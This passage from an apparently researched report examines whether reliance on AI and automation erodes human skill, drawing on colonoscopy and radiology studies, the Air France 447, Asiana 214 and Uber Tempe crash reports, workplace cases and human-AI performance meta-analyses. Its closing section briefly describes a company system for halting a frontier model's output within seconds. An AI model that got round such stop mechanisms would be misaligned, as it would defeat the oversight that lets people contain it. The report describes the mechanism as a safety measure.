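The study did not compare the less experienced group with doctors who never had AI. On average, the less experienced doctors began the final phase about 17 months after the first, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve. Their adjusted rate stayed level, so the AI could have slowed their learning without lowering their rate. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

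*Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill, judging from a polyp's appearance whether it is an adenoma. The Montreal study analysed 2,855 polyps over more than four years. Accuracy with AI improved, while accuracy without it did not change significantly. Twelve of the 30 doctors never used the AI for this task, so the unaided results come partly from doctors it could not have deskilled.

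### Doctors who trained with AI

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, each over their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more serrated polyps and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. These results are the opposite of what people worried about never-skilling would expect, which is that doctors who learn with AI may never learn to search without it. Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI-trained doctors may have learned to look more thoroughly because of the frequent alerts during training.

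The comparison includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With that much variation, a five-point gap between two groups of three doctors could easily come from who happened to be in each group. The result does show that a doctor can train with AI and still be able to work without it.

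How much doctors rely on the AI may depend on their career stage. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used it. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors mostly did their own searching and used the AI as a backup, while most late-career doctors stopped using it because false alarms distracted them. None relied on it entirely. If this pattern is common, studies of very experienced doctors may include many who barely use the AI, and the doctors most exposed to its effects would be those least skilled at working without it.

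### The study in US veterans' hospitals

The largest colonoscopy study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026), compared 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. It covered about 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors improved whether their initial detection rates were low or high. The study did not measure unaided performance.

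The researchers knew which facilities had the AI but not whether a doctor had switched it on for a given colonoscopy. The 54.9% figure therefore covers examinations done both with and without AI. Any loss in those done without it was too small to cancel the overall gain, but there may have been few of them. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three-quarters said they used the AI in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

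Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on skill remains undetermined. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, summarises an editorial published with the study, which warns that AI could act as a crutch for trainees and hide gaps in their skill until someone takes it away. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. That makes sense given the gain in detection, but it will leave no facilities without AI to compare with. To learn about skill, the service would have to record when the AI is off, including during breakdowns, and compare the same doctors' results over time.

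The value of the extra detection also affects how much a hospital should worry about losing it. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, the additional adenomas were mostly tiny, and detection of advanced adenomas was similar with and without AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a US analysis of health records in which, with AI, cancers appeared between colonoscopies at nearly half the rate seen in earlier practice. The analysis, like the Polish study, compares different periods, so other improvements in care could account for some of the difference. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

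### When AI misleads radiologists

Radiology research has mostly studied how radiologists work while they are using AI. Researchers usually show radiologists old images with known diagnoses and vary the AI's suggestions. This tests whether radiologists can notice and correct the AI's errors, but not whether they could do the work without it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. With wrong ones, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 45% for the most experienced.

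In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict whose accuracy would improve with AI help. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior radiologists will catch the AI's mistakes.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why help from a good AI may not improve results. They gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's history. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy. The AI's predictions did not improve it on average, because they raised accuracy when the AI was confident but lowered it when the AI was uncertain.

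The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader who weighs each piece of evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. For example, if a harmless shadow looks a little like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist may take the AI's answer as confirmation and become too sure.

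These results fit with those of Dratsch and colleagues better than they first appear to. It is hard to know when to trust an AI, so a radiologist can ignore correct advice in one case and follow wrong advice in the next. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with AI assistance.

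### Dividing the reading in breast screening

Since those experiments, large studies have tested AI in working breast screening programmes. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and they or their colleagues then decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. AI can replace one of the two readers, sort the scans by risk so that fewer need two readers, or clear the lowest-risk scans without a radiologist.

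Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested AI as the second reader in a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist and the AI together would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would halve the radiologists' initial reading, and a person would still look at every scan.

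The strongest evidence on sorting by risk comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

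Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, is a better test of what screening misses. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

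In PRAIM, a German study, the AI labelled some scans as probably normal and raised an alert if a radiologist dismissed one that it considered highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women and found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than MASAI's. With the alert, the radiologist still searches first and the AI checks the radiologist's work, much as Fitts proposed in 1951.

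Evidence for letting AI clear scans alone is less direct. Lauritzen and colleagues (2022) simulated this on past mammograms from 114,421 Danish women. The AI would have cleared the low-risk scans and sent the most suspicious for further tests, leaving the rest to radiologists. Radiologists would have read 63% fewer scans, and the programme would have caught 69.7% of cancers, compared with 70.8% under the existing system. A simulation cannot show how radiologists would behave once they no longer saw the low-risk scans.

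None of these figures includes the extra work of returning to reading without AI. In MASAI, radiologists made about 61,000 readings in the AI group and 110,000 in the comparison group. If a programme cut its staff to match the smaller number and then lost the AI, its radiologists would have to make about 80% more readings to resume double reading. The programme could delay screening for a few days with little harm, but in a longer outage it would need more radiologists, even if none of them had lost any skill.

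How the work is divided also affects what practice radiologists keep. If AI acts as second reader or sorts scans by risk, at least one radiologist still sees every scan, though each may read fewer. If AI clears the low-risk scans alone, radiologists stop seeing most normal ones, and they might become too ready to suspect cancer when they return to reading all scans. The trials did not test this, so it is a guess based on how the work would change.

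### Radiologists' skill after long use

No published study appears to have measured how well radiologists read images without AI after using it for months or years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on clinicians' unaided skill after they had used AI, the Polish colonoscopy study. The review missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies, but those were also about colonoscopy.

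Screening programmes could fill this gap without withholding AI from patients for long. Starting before the AI is introduced, they could regularly have radiologists read old scans with known outcomes without AI. Radiologists may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so these tests would measure skill better than they measure everyday vigilance. Trials in which the same radiologists read scans for both the AI group and the group without AI could help measure vigilance, by showing whether detection in the group without AI changes as the radiologists spend longer using AI.

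The research on trainees has a similar limitation. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight doctors training in radiology score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. The trainees worked without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the process. When AI was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases. With AI they made smaller errors and agreed with one another more, and they generally resisted the AI's larger mistakes.

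Savardi and colleagues use "deskilling" to mean failing to overcome the AI's errors, which is closer to automation bias. Their results suggest that residents can use a good AI critically on a narrow task, but do not show whether the residents became better or worse at scoring X-rays without the AI.

Other trials have tested what trainees learned. In one, described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two experiments with medical students, in which training with AI improved students' ability to spot hip fractures but made no significant difference to their reading of chest X-rays. The hip-fracture students practised on 100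 cases and the chest X-ray students on 15, and the chest AI was less accurate because it had to look for many conditions at once.

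## Accident reports, workplace case studies and surveys

Accident investigators can often use flight recorders, cameras and the machine's own data to reconstruct, second by second, what happened when a machine stopped without warning and somebody had to take over with lives at stake. Experiments and hospital records seldom show this. A single case proves that a takeover can fail and shows the sequence of events, but not how often takeovers fail, because nobody counts the successful ones. It also seldom isolates a cause, since one accident may involve tired people, a confusing display and poor training.

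### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge.

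| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat took control and began raising the nose |
| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounded twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 30 seconds | The left-hand display showed the correct speed again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returned and sounded for 54 seconds, while the pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose |
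| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain came back, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

When the autopilot handed back control, the aircraft was in almost level flight but starting to roll, and its engine thrust was slightly too low for level flight. The computers had also dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. In the BEA's simulation of what would have happened if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in height and nose angle. The procedure for lost airspeed was simply to set a known nose angle and thrust, then work out which readings were wrong.

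The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed rapidly. The second copilot noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell with its nose still up.

The displays gave the copilots little help. Messages listed the automatic systems they had lost, but none showed that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, sometimes displaying a command to climb. Later the stall warning became misleading too. The computers treated the readings that trigger it as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he then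 raised the nose, and the warning stopped.

The copilots noticed at once that they had to take over, and they knew within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. But they did not understand the situation. Neither called for the procedure for lost airspeed readings or mentioned the stall. The BEA thinks the copilot who was flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, since he later reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

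The copilots also lacked skill, though they probably hadn't lost it through disuse. They had never trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the lost-airspeed procedure. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, when they were expecting the warning. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. In the previous month, one had made only one landing and the other two, about as few as the long-haul pilots who flew less precisely in Haslbeck and Hoermann's tests. But practice at landing might not have helped much in a stall at 38,000 feet.

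Authority was unclear as well. The captain had implied that the right-hand copilot would stand in for him, although this pilot had 2,936 flying hours and his colleague had 6,547. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced pilot gradually took the lead, though neither of them said so. At one point he took the controls, and his colleague took them back almost immediately. Both then hoped the captain would help, but he had not seen how the trouble began, and recovery was already doubtful when he returned.

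### Crews that kept flying after the same failure

To find out whether a different crew would have responded in the same way, BEA investigators examined thirteen other flights by five airlines on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all thirteen, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits and every crew later got the autopilot back. Most crews held their altitude to within about 1,000 feet. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

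These crews succeeded by giving priority to flying the aircraft, not by making a better diagnosis. They either kept the nose where it had been or descended. Four of them failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and there was no sign that any of the thirteen had carried out the official procedure. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. A person can therefore take over successfully with a poor understanding of the fault, provided that the system is stable and they disturb it as little as possible.

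Another flight came closer to disaster in 2003, when the pilots of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM lost their airspeed readings. Both pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. Their height varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes. They were startled into much the same first mistake as the Air France pilot, but they acted on the stall warning.

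The comparison suggests that the surprise, the missed procedure and the disbelief in the first stall warning were not unique to the Air France crew. The sustained nose-up commands were much more unusual, and the BEA could offer only possible explanations for them. The thirteen flights cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the investigators chose them for their available recordings and crew reports and left out other known events for lack of information.

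Because the earlier flights had ended safely and a procedure existed, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators thought they had the risk under control. They had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. An employer could make the same mistake by counting AI outages that did no damage without checking how staff handled them.

### A partial takeover at San Francisco

On the Air France flight, the automation disengaged suddenly, with an alarm. On Asiana Airlines flight 214, a pilot switched off part of the automation without realising it. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013 and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

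The crew had let the aircraft get too high. The pilot flying tried to descend faster, but the autopilot mode he selected made the aircraft start climbing, because he had set a target altitude above its current one. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, the system that adjusts engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. He then flew the aircraft down by hand. He, the instructor beside him and the third pilot watching all missed the change of mode, so nobody was controlling the speed.

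At 500 feet the speed was correct but falling, the engines were still idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. At about 200 feet they noticed that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

The pilots came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. According to slides from an NTSB board meeting, the autothrottle would have resumed speed control if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching them off and on again, though not on this kind of approach, and the 777 manuals did not mention it. On flight 214, the two were never off together.

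The pilot first failed to notice that there was anything to take over. He knew he was steering but probably assumed that the machine was still controlling the speed. Skill mattered too, because the crew had already mismanaged the descent, and the NTSB listed the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches among the contributing factors. It also listed fatigue, the instructor's poor supervision and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not explained well enough.

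Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* quotes the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying the pilots "over-relied on automated systems that they didn't fully understand". The NTSB also recommended more hand-flying, which would address the over-reliance, but a pilot can fly well by hand and still misread what an automatic system is doing. On this flight, a clear signal that nothing was controlling the speed might have helped more than extra practice.

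### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to step in if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her the whole time, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

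By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it needed to brake harder than its design allowed. Uber had ruled out emergency braking by the system and was relying on the operator to intervene. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency brakes. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour. Drivers in the simulator experiments needed more than one second on average to take back control.

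The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It found that neither the operator's driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor. So the takeover failed because she wasn't watching, and more driving practice would not have prevented the crash. A second person or system checking the road might have prevented it, but Uber had switched to a single operator in each car.

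The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people stop watching a machine carefully once they trust it. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an overview of its work on vehicle automation, the board extends this warning to safety drivers in general. The Tempe crash alone can't establish this general claim, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars, but the claim fits Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. The board also blamed Uber for lacking adequate measures against complacency.

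### Accountants without their software

Accidents happen within minutes, so we can learn more about how skill changes over years from an office that gives up a system after long use. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, now at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, and colleagues published such a case in 2018. As Lenharo recounts, a group of accountants had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

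Unlike the randomised trials, the case involves professionals who used the software in their ordinary work for years before it was removed. The system was not AI, but that hardly matters for the basic point that people can forget office work when software does it for them. It is uncertain how much of the loss was forgetting, because an office takes on new people over ten years, and anyone who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the tasks.

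A study of one office also can't show how common this problem is. Researchers are more likely to write up an office where the staff struggled than one where they picked up the old work in an afternoon. Forgetting how to do a routine task may do little harm if a manual explains it and the deadline is a week away.

### A year of AI in cancer treatment

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system for planning radiation treatment at a five-site North American hospital group. The AI proposes how much radiation to deliver to each part of the body, and staff review and adjust the plan. The study involved 15 cancer doctors, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. It included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

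Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better, but some staff began to check less. One dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. Staff stayed more alert with unusual cases, where some experienced doctors ignored the AI altogether. A few people kept in practice, for example by making one plan a week without the AI.

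By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. One thought she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if she lost the AI. Her concern could reflect lost skill, but faster planning had also allowed the hospital to treat more patients, and even a dosimetrist who had lost no skill might fall behind on a workload set for people with AI.

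The nearest thing to a test was an informal exercise in one workshop, where the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI. They succeeded but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. Ehsan and colleagues give no times for the exercise or for earlier plans, so we can't tell how much slower the dosimetrists were. The paper also attributes a quotation from the exercise to a physicist instead of a dosimetrist, and elsewhere it quotes a physicist numbered 14, although the group had only 12 people.

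The researchers took part in the events they observed. When staff grew concerned, the team added a feature that showed who had changed a plan and why. In the workshops, participants discussed lost skill, and one doctor's comment prompted others to reinterpret past near-misses as signs of it. They may have been recognising a real problem that nobody had named before, or fitting ordinary mistakes into a story that the group now shared. The study is good evidence that staff changed how they worked and became worried about it, but weaker evidence that they got worse at planning. The hospital could have checked for a decline by timing and scoring a few unaided plans before the AI arrived and again a year later.

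### What surveys ask

In a survey published in June 2026, 77% of US physicians and 70% of US nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Lenharo. The article gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the exact question, and both omissions limit what the survey can show. Without the question, it is unclear whether respondents were thinking of a distant risk, of their colleagues or of something they had already noticed in themselves.

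Answers also depend on the tool. Only a quarter of the surveyed doctors in the US veterans' hospitals, who had used the colonoscopy AI, worried about relying on it too much. The two surveys asked different people about different things, so both figures could be right, but an employer should be wary of applying the 77% to any particular system.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, about times they had used generative AI at work. The workers reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort this took compared with working without AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

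This may be the beginning of automation bias, or it may be sensible behaviour, because someone who knows that the AI handles a task well has less reason to check its work. The survey didn't measure whether the work was right or whether people could have done it alone. It also can't show whether the confidence or the lack of checking came first.

### Why self-reports are a poor guide to unaided skill

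Someone who always uses a machine has no recent unaided work from which to judge their own ability. They see only the joint result, which may be improving while their own ability declines. They may also have lost some of the knowledge needed to judge it, since a person who has forgotten a step in a procedure may not realise that the step exists.

People misjudge their own skills in both directions. Gillen's airline pilots overrated their flying, whereas the older drivers who relied more on GPS had less confidence in their sense of direction but navigated no worse. An employer can't correct for this by marking everyone's answers down, because some people are too confident and others too worried.

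In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with between 21 and 36 people each time. Participants attempted four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. 95% answered the simplest problem correctly, and 48% the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right.

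Only those who had used ChatGPT rated their answers, so the two figures may not cover the same people, and the sample is too small to estimate the gap reliably. People also had AI available when they solved the problems. If they can't tell whether the answer in front of them is right, they are unlikely to be better at predicting how they would manage when the AI is down.

Workers can probably report what they have done more accurately than how good they are. An employer could ask when they last completed a task without the AI, how long it took and whether anyone checked the result. If skill depends on recent practice, as it seemed to among pilots, the employer could at least use the answers to decide whom to test first.

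## The case for giving each task to whoever performs it best

If a machine does a task better than a person, the cases an employer reserves for human practice will, on average, turn out worse than they could have. In an office this means some lost output, but in a hospital or on the road people can die. The patients and road users put at risk benefit only if the machine later fails and the practice makes a difference. These losses occur every day, even though the machine may not fail for years. Anyone who wants to reserve work for people therefore has to show that failures are frequent or serious enough to justify them.

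### How large the gains are

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the taxis and 4.06 for people. At those rates, a city that gave driving back to people to keep them in practice would have nearly three extra crashes for every million miles they drove.

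The comparison is imperfect. In the study itself, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read descriptions of the Waymo crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, but for human drivers they used crashes that police had recorded. Drivers don't report every crash they should, so this difference probably makes people look slightly safer than they are. Results also varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* lists Waymo crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

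The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the driverless taxis stayed off freeways during the study and often drove empty, so there were fewer people in them to be injured. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Empty cars may make these figures look better too.

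The average for human drivers includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Reserving some driving for alert professionals would probably cause fewer extra crashes than you would expect from that average, but these studies did not measure how many fewer.

AI helps doctors find more adenomas, and in at least one test it diagnosed better without a doctor. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If that gap held for real patients, a hospital that kept doctors in charge of every diagnosis to preserve their skill would be accepting worse diagnoses.

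AI has also taken over much of the work of writing software. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) report in *Managing the Human Fallback* that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. This figure doesn't measure how much more work gets done. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments with 4,867 developers in which those with AI completed 26% more tasks. They also cite a trial in which 16 highly experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were faster. The experiments and the trial used tools that are now out of date.

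Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that these gains may depend on people who learned their trade before AI, because experienced staff know what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer. In one experiment, consultants who used AI on a task it could not solve followed its confident errors and did about 19 percentage points worse. Brookings also cites payroll data showing a relative fall of about 16% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and infers that firms are failing to train their next experts. Margondai and colleagues point out that interest rates and earlier over-hiring could also explain why junior software jobs have fared worse than senior ones. Brookings also assumes that AI will keep needing expert supervision, which a supporter of giving each task to whoever performs it best would dispute.

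### When a person has the final say

An employer might hope to avoid choosing between a person and an AI by having them work on every case together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two combined. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

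The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). They beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

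The hotel figures suggest that letting people practice on some of the work can lower accuracy less than having them supervise the AI. If the AI handled nine reviews in ten alone and people did the tenth unaided, overall accuracy would be about 71%, two points below the AI's own. When a person decides every case with the AI's advice, accuracy is four points below the AI's own, and that person gets no practice working unaided.

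In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mainly evidence against that arrangement. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job, and these showed a small average gain that could be due to chance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open whether the problem was fading. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, suggests that it is not. People again did better with AI than without it (0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Results were better where people and AI divided the work, but other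 features of those experiments could explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

The experiments measured performance while the AI was working. Someone who adds nothing under those conditions may still be the only one who can do the job during an outage. The meta-analyses therefore support taking people out of routine decisions that the AI makes better, but they don't show that an employer can do without a fallback.

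### Skills that people can let go

An employer could also accept that some skills will disappear. Calculators are the usual precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two classroom reviews, Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), in which calculators helped students' skills. This is good evidence that a tool need not weaken the skill it replaces. But the students were still taking mathematics classes, so the reviews do not show what would happen if people stopped learning arithmetic.

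Writing very efficient code is a closer example of a skill that most programmers did give up. They needed it when memory and processor time were expensive. Brookings describes how cheap hardware removed that need, and the skill survived only in niches such as graphics and high-frequency trading. Brookings counts this as a loss because the old constraints had forced programmers to invent better algorithms. The programs still run, though, and hardware is unlikely to become scarce again so suddenly that everyone would have to write efficient code immediately.

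Calculators have similar advantages. Users can easily tell when one has died, they can usually borrow another, and the sum can wait. One calculator's failure doesn't affect the others. Users also decide what to calculate, so they keep practising that part of the work. But when an AI schedules a hospital's operations, its mistakes may look like sensible decisions, one outage can affect every ward, and patients keep arriving. The calculator precedent therefore supports giving up skills when a substitute is always available or the work can wait, but offers little support for giving up a skill that people will need within minutes of a failure.

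### Fallbacks other than a practised person

Keeping everyone in practice is expensive, and other fallbacks may be enough. But each fallback works only under certain conditions, and some failures could disable both the machine and its backup.

| Fallback | When it is enough | What could disable it along with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Stopping harms nobody and the work can wait | A fault in the parts needed for stopping |
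| Second system | It can do the essential work and take over in time | Shared data, software, power or supplier |
| Slower service | Staff can handle the urgent cases by hand | Loss of the records that staff need |
| A few specialists | Few sites fail at once and the specialists can reach them in time | One failure that hits every site |
| Remote helpers | The machine can tell that it needs help and can wait safely | A network failure, or too many requests at once |

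Singh and colleagues describe how a Waymo car asks a remote specialist for guidance when the road ahead is ambiguous. Because each specialist can serve many cars, they get regular practice with problems that are rare for any one car. If 1,000 cars each need help once a day and 20 specialists share the requests, each specialist handles 50 a day. But if a power cut darkened a city's traffic lights and every car asked for help within a few minutes, each specialist would have a queue of 50, and the cars would need somewhere safe to wait. Remote help would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the Uber system had less than six seconds and never classified the person it was tracking as a pedestrian.

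A second automatic system can act within seconds, but it adds less protection if it tends to fail for the same reasons as the first. If two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together slightly more than 0.1% of the time, which is over ten times as often. Air France 447 had more than one airspeed probe, but ice probably blocked them at about the same time.

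Shared failures are harder to see in AI. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from one family to check the work of models from another, and warned that different families may still make similar errors. A human backup is not fully independent either, because human and machine judgments can be correlated when both rely on the same literature, data or assumptions, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). An employer who buys a second AI as a backup should test both systems on the same difficult cases and count how often both are wrong.

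A slower service also needs a way to catch up. If staff can do a fifth of the normal work by hand, a five-day outage leaves four days of work undone. If the restored system has a tenth of its capacity to spare, clearing the backlog takes 40 working days. That may be tolerable for expense claims, but a hospital would need staff with the skill to pick out the urgent patients.

Retained specialists need regular work without the machine, and so do the people who will succeed them.

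### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company tries to contain its most advanced models, including with a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output also stops if the system itself fails. The system covers research work and acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program.

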